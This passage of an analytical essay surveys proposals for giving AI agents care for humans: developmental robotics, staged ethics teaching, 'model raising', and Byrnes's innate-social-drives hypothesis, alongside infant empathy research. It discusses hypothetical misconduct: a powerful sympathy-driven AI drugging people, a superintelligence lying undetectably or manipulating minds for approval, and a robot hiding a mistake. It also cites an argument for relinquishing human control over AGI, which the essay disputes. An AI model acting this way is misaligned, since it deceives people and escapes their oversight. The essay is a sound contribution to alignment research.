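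Other studies cover other steps. Mori and Kuniyoshi simulated a fetus with 198 muscles and 198 neural oscillators to study how ordered movement might arise from the interaction of body and surroundings. Watanabe, Ogino and Asada built the robot mentioned earlier, which learned to read faces from a caregiver who mirrored its expressions. Takahashi and colleagues had a robot interpret another's behavior by using its own value function to estimate whether each move brought the other closer to a goal. Empathic DQN does something similar when it trades places with the cat, so the staged and direct-reward approaches share at least one technique.

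In 2012, Asada and colleagues wrote that they hoped to combine the blurry-vision and face-reading models in future work, using Affetto, a robot with the realistic face of a one- to two-year-old. Their more ambitious goal was for a robot to form a concept of pain beyond registering a sensor reading. Two years later, Asada wrote that no computational model of the whole process existed yet, and in a follow-up review he described his proposal as a conceptual model (Asada, 2014). The component studies show that robots can learn some of the individual steps, but not that one step leads to the next or that a robot that learned them all would be kind.

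### Teaching ethics to a general intelligence

At the AGI-08 workshop in 2008, Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj presented a sequence for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. It has four stages, which Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, set out as follows:

- **Pre-ethical:** Empathy is usually present but erratic, and the agent shows no consistent regard for others' rights or feelings.
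- **Conventional:** The agent understands fairness and the Golden Rule. It empathizes most reliably with those who resemble it or who are in situations it has experienced.
- **Mature:** It uses reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar individuals and situations, and to judge when to act on empathy and when not to.
- **Enlightened:** It has compassion for all sentient beings, gives up on moral certainty and watches itself for lapses.

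A conventional robot that had often run low on power might understand Ruth's exhaustion but not her dread of a phone call. A mature robot could infer her dread. The sequence combines Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which focus on justice, with Carol Gilligan's account of moral judgment based on empathy and relationships. Goertzel and Bugaj hold that an agent reaches the mature stage only by integrating the two.

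Their last stage is an ideal that few adults reach, whereas Asada's sequence ends with feelings that most adults have had. A later stage is therefore morally better in their scheme but only more complex in Asada's.

Goertzel and Pitt argue that teaching should fit the agent's stage, since a lesson on the abstract nature of justice won't help an AGI that hasn't yet learned to share with its peers. Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, add that nobody should expect an agent to follow a principle without many examples of it from its own actions or observations. They also expect early AGI to learn largely by imitation, so it would learn from how its teacher behaves as well as from what the teacher says. If Ruth praises honesty and then lies to her sister on the phone, the robot learns from both. Goertzel and Pitt think such an inconsistency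 can even be useful if the robot asks about it, because it may reveal a subtlety the robot had missed.

Goertzel and Pitt don't follow the human model for goals, because people are not consistently ethical and human empathy has roots in an infant's physical contact with its parents, which a robot or a video-game character never has. They recommend explicit, fairly stable top-level goals, with staged teaching to help the agent understand and pursue them. Although they strongly favor stages, their proposal is close to the top right cell of the earlier table, which combines an unchanging reward with ordered experience.

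None of this tests the four stages. Goertzel and Pitt describe plans for human players to teach game characters in OpenCog, their open-source AGI project. The characters' drives at the time included energy, certainty and company, and the designers had not chosen these drives to promote friendliness.

### Care and letting go

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik starts from the idea that parents have always faced a version of the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI's goals fit human goals. Each generation of children grows up in a slightly different world. Caregivers pass on their values, but they also give children a protected space to try out new ones and sometimes reject the old. Gopnik calls this skill the intelligence of care.

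A deeper objection to a fixed reward than Asada's is that people's wants can conflict and change. Ruth may want a third glass of wine and also want to have stopped at two, so a robot that tries to learn what she wants will find a contradiction. Even if it found a clear answer, that answer might be out of date in ten years. Gopnik thinks that a truly intelligent system would have to recognize when its goals should change.

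Gopnik's description of caring itself, however, is close to the reward formula. A father looking after a baby extends his own interests to include the baby's, which in the notation used here means a high *b* for one particular person. Social contract theories, by contrast, explain cooperation as a trade in which independent parties each give something up. In *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, Gopnik (2023) argues that care also fits utilitarian and Kantian ethics poorly, partly because it grows out of close personal relationships. The disagreement with the direct approach is mainly over how an agent comes to have such interests, and whether anyone could write down the other person's good in advance.

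Gopnik proposes that humans care for the AI, which doesn't imply that the AI will care for them. In a November 2025 lecture, available through UC Berkeley News (2026), Gopnik described a system that others care for as "the secret of human intelligence", a claim about intelligence rather than kindness. The column's argument isn't supported by an experiment, and the column includes no procedure for engineers to follow. In an interview with Early Childhood Matters (2025), Gopnik acknowledged that researchers don't know very much about the intelligence of caregiving.

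Mossakowski and Grass (2026) take the parental analogy further in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*. They want humans to gradually reduce their control over a developing AGI and eventually negotiate with it as an independent subject. They argue that external constraints become inadequate once an AI plausibly has moral status, and that trying to keep control forever could provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent.

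A caregiver can withdraw help without handing over authority. Asada's caregiver lets go of the arm so that the learner can discover what it controls. Ruth can do the same, and can stop explaining her moods once the robot reads them well, while keeping the off switch. Evidence that gradually withdrawing help improves learning would therefore not be evidence that humans should give up control.

### Raising a language model

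Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, apply the idea of an upbringing to large language models. Developers first train such a model to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skills, and then train it to behave well. Aydin and colleagues object that values added this late form a thin coating, which a cunning prompt or some further training can remove. They would change the text itself in five ways:

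- **First-person perspective:** One continuing "I" encounters everything. Instead of the bare text of *Moby Dick*, the model would see an entry that begins with the "I" sitting down to read it.
- **Lived experience:** Facts arrive with context and reflection. The "I" might read about a scientist who faked data and notice how one lie led to others.
- **Social interaction:** The "I" appears in scripted conversations as a student, a friend or a relative.
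- **Scaffolded order:** Simple definitions of honesty come first, then historical cases of corruption, and later hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.
- **Early commitment to values:** The chosen values shape the text from the first word of training.

An existing model would rewrite the training data for a new one. Aydin and colleagues accept that users can talk today's models out of their values, but they point out that nobody would be trying to do so during the rewriting. The new model would learn only from the rewritten text. They hope it would absorb the existing model's values along with its knowledge, and hold those values more firmly than the existing model does.

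The "I" is meant to connect the model's skills and values to a single observer. For example, the same observer might learn chemistry, hear why poisoning people is wrong and talk to a worried friend. Aydin and colleagues suggest that this may make it harder for the model to use its knowledge of chemistry in ways that violate those values.

The caregiver in model raising is a character in the training text. A kind grandfather explains why kindness matters and the "I" agrees with him, while the model learns to predict both sides of the conversation. The grandfather's lines are fixed, so they don't respond to the model's mistakes or give it less help as it improves. Of the three ingredients of staging, model raising therefore has an ordered curriculum but little real scaffolding. It also changes the order, content and narrator of the text at once, so a successful raised model would not by itself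 show that order mattered.

Aydin and colleagues report no experiment and present their paper as ideas to consider. They concede that a raised model might adapt less easily to new roles, and that the method may be only one of several layers of protection.

It would also be hard to tell what values a raised model had absorbed. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, try to restore some of the readability that makes a written reward attractive. They list ethical properties in order of priority, and a short program compares possible actions by the highest-priority property on which they differ. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is hiding. Telling the truth endangers a life, which has priority 100, while lying violates truthfulness, which has priority 50, so the program ranks the lie higher without a written exception for attackers. If two actions tie at every level, the program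 reports the case as undecided, and Drechsler and Plump suggest turning such cases into new lessons for the model.

In their demonstration, though, someone has already labeled each action as dangerous, dishonest or manipulative, and Drechsler and Plump say the program can't check those labels against the real world. They have built the comparison step but only outlined how its results would feed into training, so they haven't yet used formal raising to train an agent.

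### Three arguments for an upbringing

These proposals rely on three arguments, which need different kinds of evidence.

Asada relies mostly on prerequisites, the idea that a learner needs earlier skills to acquire later ones. Some of this is close to a matter of logic, since a robot can't learn to hold back a response it doesn't have. But the component studies don't show that skipping a stage would block the next one, and some of Asada's own evidence raises doubts about whether it would. He cites patients in whom damage to one part of the frontal lobe impaired cognitive empathy, while damage to another part impaired emotional empathy, and he takes the two to be separate, complementary systems. An adult can apparently keep one after losing the other, though a child might still need one to develop the other.

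Even if an agent must learn one thing before another, its designer doesn't have to plan the order. Empathic DQN learns about harm to itself first without a caregiver or a lesson plan. A robot that met Ruth's easy and hard days in random order could also learn from the easy ones first and make sense of the hard ones later. Planning the order helps only if hard days do damage when they come too early, or waste more time than the designer can spare. The experiments on order discussed later can test this.

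Aydin and colleagues rely on *entanglement*, the idea that values learned early become bound up with abilities. This could mean that the values are harder to remove, or that removing them would also damage the abilities. Aydin and colleagues hope for the second, a model that "couldn't even function" without its values. Entanglement is only a proposal for now, but one test would be to train a model raised in stages and an ordinary one toward the same harmful goal, then compare how long each takes to adopt it and how much ability each loses.

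If this method makes values hard to remove, it will also preserve mistakes. If the model that rewrites the training text tends to flatter, its student's flattery will be as hard to remove as its honesty. This puts Aydin and colleagues at odds with Gopnik, who wants the young to be able to revise what they inherit. A designer would have to be very confident in a set of values before making them permanent, but much of the appeal of raising an agent in stages was that nobody had to write its values down correctly at the start.

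The third argument, which has the best support, is that a caregiver supplies information that a fixed signal lacks. Ruth could tell the robot in one sentence whether the noise of the vacuuming had driven her out to the porch. A caregiver can also see what the robot has misunderstood and choose the next example accordingly, which a fixed set of recordings can't do. Watanabe's robot learned to read faces from a caregiver's mirroring, so at least part of this has worked in practice.

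But a designer who prefers a fixed empathy reward can use the same information. Ruth's remark about the noise could improve *Ŵ* while the rule for calculating the reward stayed the same. The argument therefore supports involving a caregiver more than it supports stages. Learning from a caregiver also makes the robot depend on the caregiver's honesty and self-knowledge. When Ruth says she is fine when she isn't, she gives the robot a wrong label for an expression it might otherwise have read correctly.

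## The case for a few innate drives plus ordinary learning

Asada's sequence gives a robot no motive to act on the feelings it shares with Ruth. The *compact-value-generator hypothesis* starts with that motive. It holds that a few innate drives, combined with general learning in a social world, produce most of what people value. If so, the drives are much simpler than the values they produce, and ordinary social contact is enough for those values to develop without a planned upbringing.

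Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has defended this view in the most detail. He guesses that describing the human reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything one adult likes would take millions or billions. Specific likes, such as a taste for bitter marmalade, are presumably learned rather than each coded by its own gene.

In an artificial agent, an innate drive is a term that the programmer writes into the reward function. The view therefore closely resembles the fixed empathy reward, differing mainly in what the designer relies on. Byrnes, in *Two paths forward* (2022), contrasts designers who pick a goal and try to make the AI pursue it with designers who copy human social drives and trust the process that turns drives into goals. A designer using a fixed empathy reward works out which behavior would score highest,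 while Byrnes asks what a learner with these social drives would come to want. He admits that answering this would take a textbook nobody has written yet. The AI he has in mind learns continually, as a brain does, unlike today's language models.

### Simple drives, complicated values

Byrnes (2026), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts out close to random and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that produce the rewards. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives some evidence for the split. A 2023 study found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which is where this view would put a species' built-in instructions.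 Another study found a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant. But nobody has yet found the circuit that Byrnes thinks produces compassion.

The best argument that the drives must be simple comes from Alex Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Turner imagines an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows where in the network it will be or what form it will take, so nobody can write code that looks it up. The same problem applies to the genome and the brain. The genome can build a circuit that responds to cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive at a predictable place, but it can't build one that fires whenever someone thinks about their family, because that concept doesn't exist at birth and has no fixed location once it is learned.

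The brains of people born blind are organized quite differently from those of sighted people. This counts against a possibility Turner considers, that concepts such as the concept of a person end up in roughly the same place in everyone. A circuit connected to the usual place would miss the concept in people born blind, so if that circuit were the reason people cared about each other, people born blind would care less.

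One critic replied that the genome doesn't need to specify where the brain stores a concept. The brain learns to predict its own bodily reactions, so the thought of an armed stranger sets off old fear circuits without any gene for "armed stranger". Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts. Byrnes similarly proposes that parts of the learning subsystem learn to predict innate reactions, which connects those reactions to new concepts.

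Turner and Quintin Pope, then a computer science student at Oregon State University, built a theory of values on this argument. According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), reward forms values, which are influences on decisions that switch on in particular contexts. For example, when someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After many such moments, the person has a "shard", a learned tendency that favors the friendship whenever it is relevant. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the idea, explains a person's values by two variables, their hardwired reward circuitry and their experience.

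Defenders of the hypothesis disagree about how much innate drives and learning each contribute. Pope and Turner call the reward circuitry crude, while Byrnes thinks it is intricate, though far less so than the desires it produces. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Beren Millidge gives more weight to culture, arguing that values are mainly concepts people pick up through language, and that low-level rewards then connect these concepts to behavior. On this view, Ruth's kindness would owe a good deal to what she had heard and read about kindness.

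A critique from behavior genetics, *The heritability of human values* (2022), argues that shard theory gives genes too small a role. Part of its evidence is that the heritability of behavioral traits tends to rise with age, though one might expect experience to weaken the effect of genes. Byrnes finds the rise unsurprising because children have to live as their parents do, while adults have had decades to try other ways of living and keep the ones that suit their drives.

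### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes (2025) proposes in *Social drives 1* that a single circuit produces four kinds of social reward. Which one a person gets depends on whether they see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
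| Friend | *Sympathy Reward*: it feels good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | *Approval Reward*: it feels good when they think well of you and bad when they don't |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: it feels good when they suffer | *Provocation Reward*: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

Sympathy Reward keeps Ruth cheerful all afternoon after she hears that her sister's test results are clear. Approval Reward is the pleasure she feels when she takes a cake to a party and sees a friend's face light up at her baking. Approval Reward can also come late, as in Byrnes's example of someone who realizes, an hour after a confusing remark, that it was a compliment.

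That delayed glow requires a thought alone to trigger reward, which can't happen in most artificial agents. Byrnes uses the fear of spiders to explain how this works in people. Evolution can build a circuit that punishes the sight of a big spider, but not one that directly detects a spider out of view. If only the sight were unpleasant, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. So the brain extends the punishment itself to similar situations, including the belief that a spider is nearby. A robot with Sympathy Reward would need the same feature, or it could stop minding Ruth's burned hand by leaving the kitchen.

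Even with that feature, Sympathy Reward gives people a reason to avoid those who are suffering as well as to help them. They can look away, decide that the sufferer is unimportant or an enemy, stop seeing the sufferer as a person, or persuade themselves that everything is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to suffering. Part of his explanation is Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine oneself as compassionate because others admire compassion.

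Approval Reward also motivates people to take credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire. It can make them want to help, but it can also lead them to flatter, sugar-coat bad news and pretend not to have noticed a problem. A robot rewarded by Ruth's approval might fetch her glasses before she asked, but it might also hide a cup it had broken.

Byrnes would leave the bottom row of the table out of an AI. Schadenfreude was hard to exclude from Asada's sequence, but in Byrnes's account it depends on a separate setting that marks someone as an enemy, so a programmer could omit it. Byrnes expects side effects, and one may involve the enforcement of rules. A reader pointed out that punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see it as a sign of honesty, so approval can't explain how such punishment began. Byrnes replied that it probably began with anger at people who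 got in the way. If he is right, an AI without the bottom row might follow rules but have little motive of its own to enforce them.

The four rewards are also only some of the innate drives on Byrnes's list. He thinks humans have dozens, including separate ones for play, loneliness, love and a general interest in other people. That list is short compared with everything an adult values, but a designer who copied only sympathy and approval would be betting that the other drives don't matter much.

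### Why sympathy needs approval

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) argues that Sympathy Reward on its own leads an agent to want more pleasure and less displeasure in the world, by whatever means work best. A weak agent with that desire brings people tea, but one far more capable than people might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replace humanity with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Most people would hate the idea of such a future, even one in which they would be blissful.

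The reward formula has the same problem if *Ŵ* measures how good Ruth feels, because even when the measure is accurate, the best way to raise it is to drug her. Byrnes thinks people feel similar temptations. In *Social drives 1*, he mentions the urge to interrupt someone's meaningful struggle, or to slip a hypothetical perfect antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Most people resist, which Byrnes attributes to Approval Reward.

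It works through self-image. People tend to think of themselves as others would see them, so a thought such as "I am someone who drugs my friends" feels bad even if nobody finds out. Byrnes suspects that people check how they would look to others thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and get a small reward each time they like what they see. He calls the result pride. Over the years, people come to take pride in being honest, keeping promises and respecting other people's wishes, provided that the people they admire value those things. A robot with this kind of pride would reject the heroin drip, even if it improved Ruth's mood, because the robot would not want to be someone who drugs her.

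Byrnes tests the idea in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist worries that the desire for bliss will win in the end, perhaps by slowly shifting social norms until people accept it. The optimist replies that an agent proud of respecting people would notice the shift and object. The optimist also argues that very strong sympathy overrides everything else and very weak sympathy does nothing, so some strength in between must be useful and safe.

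That last argument fails if the agent adds up its rewards. Suppose fetching Ruth's glasses raises her welfare by 1 and takes effort that lowers the robot's reward by 0.1, while drugging her raises her welfare by 1,000 and hurts the robot's pride, lowering its reward by 50. The robot fetches the glasses if its weight on sympathy is above 0.1, but it drugs her if the weight is above 0.05, so any weight high enough to make it fetch the glasses also makes it drug her. If the loss of pride lowered its reward by 200 instead, a weight between 0.1 and 0.2 would make it fetch the glasses without drugging her. But that range would disappear if the robot could drug a second person with no further loss of pride, so the range of safe weights shrinks as the robot becomes more powerful.

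Byrnes's better answer is that pride can produce desires that aren't weighed against other gains. Someone who is proud of being honest usually doesn't calculate how much money would justify a lie. If Approval Reward reliably produced such desires, more power would not erode them. But nobody has trained an agent that way, and the argument rests largely on what people are like.

### Whom the drives cover

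A drive to help people is useful only if it responds to the right ones. Byrnes thinks the human version relies on innate cues such as faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. These cues reliably include family members and exclude bacteria. People and cultures disagree about the cases in between. Some people care about flies, and others start to care about bees after reading a blog post or noticing that their friends do.

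Byrnes worries that an AI's moral circle, the set of beings whose welfare it cares about, could be too small or too large. An AI with too small a circle may treat humans the way most humans treat bacteria, while one with too large a circle may spend resources on the happiness of teddy bears. Motivation makes the problem worse, because people decide whom to sympathize with partly by what feels better, and an AI with the same drives could do the same.

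Unlike evolution, programmers can use ordinary methods to train detectors for human faces and voices, and can choose whose approval the AI cares about. Byrnes would tune the detectors to people and let the AI's treatment of animals depend on what people want for them. But Ruth's neighbor, whose face is hard to read, might activate the detectors only weakly, while an actor weeping on television might activate them strongly. Correcting this would take experience with many different people, so the content of the AI's upbringing would matter even if the order didn't.

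### Approval without equals

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether wanting approval would still restrain an AI that nobody could catch or punish. In his pessimistic argument, he notes that when he feels tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could devise lies with no realistic chance of discovery, so it would never picture getting caught. If it still wanted admiration, it could get more by altering people's brains than by deserving it. On this view, wanting approval keeps people honest only among rough equals, who can catch each other lying.

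The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus, or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they can brainwash. Byrnes also notices that he dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he hardly minds annoying someone by openly disagreeing if he is confident that he's right. His real fear seems to be failing by his own standard of honesty. He concludes that some pride survives an extreme imbalance of power, but not automatically.

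Whether it survives may depend on how the AI acquires the pride. Byrnes describes two routes, using a wine enthusiast as an example. In the first, a man's friends admire knowledge of wine, so he learns about wine and becomes proud of it. In the second, he loves wine, comes to admire others who love it, and takes pride in being like them. Byrnes distrusts the first route for an AI because earning approval always involves coming across well but only sometimes involves being good. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest. He would instead make confusion unpleasant for the AI and understanding pleasant, hoping it would come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth.

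This is mostly one person's introspection, and he describes the same tendency in himself and admits that the familiarity may be part of the appeal. He says of his favorite overall plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", and prefers it only because the others look worse. If the plan needs the AI to get approval honestly before it gets any by sneaky means, timing matters again, including when to stop updating what the AI wants.

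### The detached lever

The hypothesis also includes an argument against relying on upbringing alone, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title refers to a scene he had heard about from an old science-fiction show. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pry off the lever that controls this power, and install it on their own ship, which can then do the same. In reality the lever would do nothing, because the machinery it controlled would still be on the alien ship.

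Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to propose raising an AI with kind but firm parents, because parenting depends on machinery that every normal child inherits. This machinery is easy to overlook because it is always there, while parenting visibly varies between families. He points out that a human upbringing wouldn't work on a fish or a lizard. Children also don't simply copy the culture they absorb. For example, those who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a new language with a full grammar.

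Yudkowsky argues, by analogy with biology, that it would be easier to program unconditional niceness than niceness that depends on how the AI is treated. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows it, because it also has to detect cold and connect the detector to the fur. Similarly, an AI that becomes kind when people treat it kindly needs everything a kind AI needs, plus a mechanism that responds to kind treatment. An AI that only maximizes paperclips lacks this mechanism, so it will still maximize paperclips after a loving childhood.

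This conclusion is hard to combine with Turner's argument, since nobody can write niceness directly into a network whose concepts don't exist yet. Byrnes's view avoids the conflict because the drives are unconditional, while the values that grow from them depend on experience. In *Two paths forward*, he writes this as a sum in which appropriate social instincts plus appropriate life experience give an AGI with prosocial goals. He adds that stories of people lovingly raising wolves and chimpanzees from birth often end with somebody losing a limb.

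### Could upbringing replace the drives?

Scott Viteri, an alignment researcher, takes nearly the opposite position. He argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, nurture matters more than nature. His reasons include that AI has advanced mostly through general methods that learn from data, rather than through knowledge that programmers put in, and that networks that work well tend to develop the same concepts. Since values are made of concepts, he expects capable AIs to have more similar values too. For example, he thinks octopuses that invented modern AI would have fairly human values, because they would first have needed factories, markets and cooperation on a huge scale. But an AI could become powerful before it becomes wise, so he wants researchers to act as good parents in the meantime.

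Viteri asked readers to imagine an AI with a human-like childhood, in which it must learn to play well with others. Byrnes replied that children play because their brains contain a play drive, not because their environment forces them to. An AI without that drive wouldn't have a human-like childhood, so programmers would have to build the drive in. Byrnes described an AI that wanders around a loving family's house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. It learns only chess, even though it has the same home a child would have. Training an AI to predict what happens in the house wouldn't help either. The AI would learn when other people say they are hungry, but it would ignore any hunger signal of its own because the signal doesn't improve its predictions.

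Viteri answered that evolution produced play because play is useful, so something similar could emerge from learning to predict. He proposed a kindergarten in which language models read different texts and exchange messages. A model that lied would lose partners with information it needed, so the models would be under pressure to be honest. Byrnes was unconvinced that communication leads to kindness, because he had known sociopaths who communicated more than most people.

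This dispute is partly about labels. Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, and in an artificial agent that would normally include the reward function, which Byrnes counts as nature. They do disagree about the kindergarten, and someone could test it. But even if it worked, its models would be honest because their partners could leave. That motive is self-interest, like that of a robot that looks after Ruth because she pays the electricity bill. The models' honesty would fail once they no longer needed their partners, just as the robot would stop looking after Ruth once it could pay the bill itself.

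Byrnes conceded that an AI that learned by imitating large numbers of children might well behave like a child, though he considered that a different proposal. Language models learn from text by people who had the drives, so they might pick up caring behavior without a Sympathy Reward of their own. This possibility is also the main gap in Yudkowsky's argument. In 2008 an AI had no machinery for responding to a loving family, but a network that has learned to predict how people respond to love has at least a model of that machinery, whether or not it also has the motives.

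### What the hypothesis predicts

The four predictions below are inferences from Byrnes's view, which he doesn't present as a list of predictions. They concern agents that learn mainly from reward.

Without the innate drives, no curriculum should produce care. Suppose Ruth takes a robot through every stage of Asada's sequence, but nothing in its reward depends on her feelings or her opinion of it. The robot may learn to read her perfectly and to help her when helping is rewarded. But Byrnes thinks a learned desire lasts only while it predicts reward, so a habit of helping to its own detriment should fade when her lessons stop. The food-sharing agents that saw their partner's hunger, but whose own reward did not depend on it, fit this prediction. A robot that kept helping to its own detriment long after anything had rewarded it for doing so would be evidence against the prediction. The test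 would have to rule out imitation of people, and count the desire for praise as an innate drive if the programmer had made praise rewarding.

Robots with the same innate drives should develop a similar core concern for others across varied but ordinary upbringings, though the details should differ. If twenty identical robots went to twenty households, some noisy, some formal and some where nobody mentions feelings, all of them should come running when someone falls, although one may bring tea and another may know to keep quiet. Byrnes suggests that designers start by mostly ignoring an AI's childhood, because a continual learner eventually settles on whatever suits its drives and surroundings. But he adds that people from very different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life, and that an AI that can edit its own code might lock in its early desires before it has had time to settle.

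Experimenters would have to define core concern in advance, or any difference could be dismissed as a detail. They could then raise several robots in each household from different random starting points. The prediction would fail if how reliably the robots helped varied much more between households than within them.

Drives without social experience should fail too. A robot that grew up in an empty house would have Sympathy Reward in its code but no learned idea of a person's feelings to trigger it. If it helped the first injured stranger it met as well as a robot that had lived with Ruth, the hypothesis would be wrong about the need for a social world. If it did worse, the experimenters should give it plenty of company. A continual learner ought to catch up, and failure to do so would be evidence of a critical period. The closest human cases are feral children and children from Romanian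 orphanages, which Byrnes cites as signs that extreme childhoods matter.

If an agent has the innate drives and enough company, elaborate staging should add little. Byrnes thinks that raising an AI in a loving family would probably work but doubts that it is necessary. Jilk and colleagues proposed in 2017 installing the instincts first and then raising the AI in such a family. The exception is a drive that runs on a schedule, because a designer who copied the drive would have to copy the schedule too. According to Asterisk, a young songbird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices it thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons signal whether each note is getting closer to the original. When it sings to a mate, the error signals quiet down and the song stays as it is. Goslings imprint on a parent early in life, and in the comments on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*,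 Byrnes speculates that the mechanism may switch off as they grow up.

This last prediction would fail if a staged robot resisted temptation better, or helped strangers more reliably, than a robot with the same drives and the same days with Ruth in random order. Defenders could explain away any such result by calling the timing innate. That claim is easy to check in an AI, because a programmer can look for a timer or a falling learning rate in the code. A critical period that nobody programmed would be harder for them to explain. The image classifiers described earlier had critical periods even at a constant learning rate. If a robot's concern for Ruth also had one, the order of its experience would matter even though its drives had no schedule, and ordinary learning would not be enough.

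## What children show about stages, deprivation and parenting

All three positions appeal to childhood. Asada's sequence for robots follows the order in which children develop, and Byrnes's proposal uses drives like those of children. A defender of a fixed empathy reward can reply that a child's basic rewards stay much the same while its abilities grow. These arguments rest partly on claims about real children, some of which psychologists have tested.

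### Hoffman's stages

Martin Hoffman, a psychologist at New York University, wrote the account of early empathy that most later researchers build on or criticize. In his account, newborns cry when they hear another baby cry. *Helping, Comforting, and Learning from Others in Childhood*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, describes the later stages. At about six months, a baby is more likely to turn toward the person who is upset, look sad and whimper. Until about 15 months, the baby's distress is egocentric, meaning the baby seeks comfort for itself. It then starts trying to comfort the other person, and by age two it begins to succeed. Hoffman's example is two-year-old David, who gave a crying friend his own teddy bear, saw that this didn't work, and fetched the friend's bear from the next room.

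On this account, concern for others depends on a cognitive step, because a baby who can't tell someone else's distress from its own can only try to relieve its own. Hoffman (2000), in *Development of Empathic Distress*, describes the adult version, in which people feel distressed, know that the feeling is a response to another's misfortune, and know that a calm face can hide pain. Doris Bischof-Köhler, in a chapter of Lamb and Keller's *Infant Development* (1991), argued that a child needs a concept of itself before it can feel an emotion and still treat that emotion as someone else's. Recognizing oneself in a mirror requires the same concept, so she expected the two abilities to appear together in the second year. In the usual mirror test, a researcher puts a red dot on a child's nose and sees whether the child touches it.

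If Hoffman and Bischof-Köhler are right, no amount of early teaching could produce concern in a baby that lacks this concept. Advocates of staging need a claim about this strong to argue that the order is necessary and not just typical.

### Concern before the mirror

In *Caring babies*, Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2020) followed 165 Israeli infants from 3 to 18 months. At each home visit, the mother pretended to hurt her finger, an experimenter pretended to hurt her knee, and the baby watched a video of another baby crying. For comparison, the mother read aloud from a science textbook and the baby watched a video of a baby babbling. Coders rated the babies' concern from 0 to 3, looking for a sober or sad face directed at the sufferer, sympathetic sounds, and movements such as leaning in.

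At three months, concern averaged 0.64 in the distress scenes and 0.25 in the neutral ones, a gap of a little over one standard deviation. At six months the averages were 1.02 and 0.27. The babies' own distress was no higher in the distress scenes at either age, and two-thirds of the three-month-olds showed none in any of them. Hoffman's account instead predicts distress first and concern much later. The coders' expectations don't seem to explain the result, because a coder who didn't know what the babies were watching gave similar ratings to a sample of the six-month videos.

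Concern then rose slowly, to 1.29 at 18 months. No children helped at 6 months, but 14% did at 12 months and 41% at 18 months. For each extra point of concern at 6 months, the odds of helping a year later were about 2.9 times as high. *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler, 2011) had reported a similar gradual rise in concern in a sample of 37.

Babies' faces are hard to read, though. In the larger study, 69% of the three-month-olds also smiled at least once while someone seemed to be in pain. Paulus, Becher and colleagues (2024), in *When do children begin to care for others?*, object that a furrowed brow may only show surprise, and that a mother reading a textbook surprises nobody. They compared an experimenter who cried with one who laughed out loud for a minute, using the same rating scale. Their study began with 127 six-month-olds, tested about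 half at 10 months and half at 14, and ended with 97 children at 18 months. The average ratings, added up from their estimates of change, were:

| Age | Concern, crying | Concern, laughing | Own distress, crying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 10 months | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 14 months | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 18 months | 1.22 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The gap at six months is statistically reliable but tiny, and the babies who scored higher on concern also tended to be upset themselves. Paulus and colleagues conclude that real concern emerges gradually in the second year. The last column seems to fit Hoffman's account, with distress peaking at 14 months and then falling as concern rises. Davidov and colleagues didn't see this peak, but they tested at 12 and 18 months and could have missed it.

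Most of the disagreement is about six-month-olds. When they watched an experimenter cry, they scored 1.13 in the Israeli study and 0.32 in the other, on what was meant to be the same scale. By 18 months the scores were 1.33 and 1.22. Either the babies differed a great deal or the coders rated them very differently, and more ratings of the same kind are unlikely to settle which. *Developing kind emotions in caring environments*, a 2026 review, still describes researchers as divided over when empathy begins.

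Both studies cast doubt on mirror recognition as a prerequisite for concern. Davidov and colleagues found that children show signs of concern about a year before most of them pass the mirror test. Paulus and colleagues tested 18-month-olds, and the 45% who passed showed slightly more concern for their mothers than those who failed, but no more for the experimenter. The difference for mothers was statistically significant only in a test that looks for an effect in the predicted direction. An older study by Zahn-Waxler and others found a clearer link between mirror recognition and concern.

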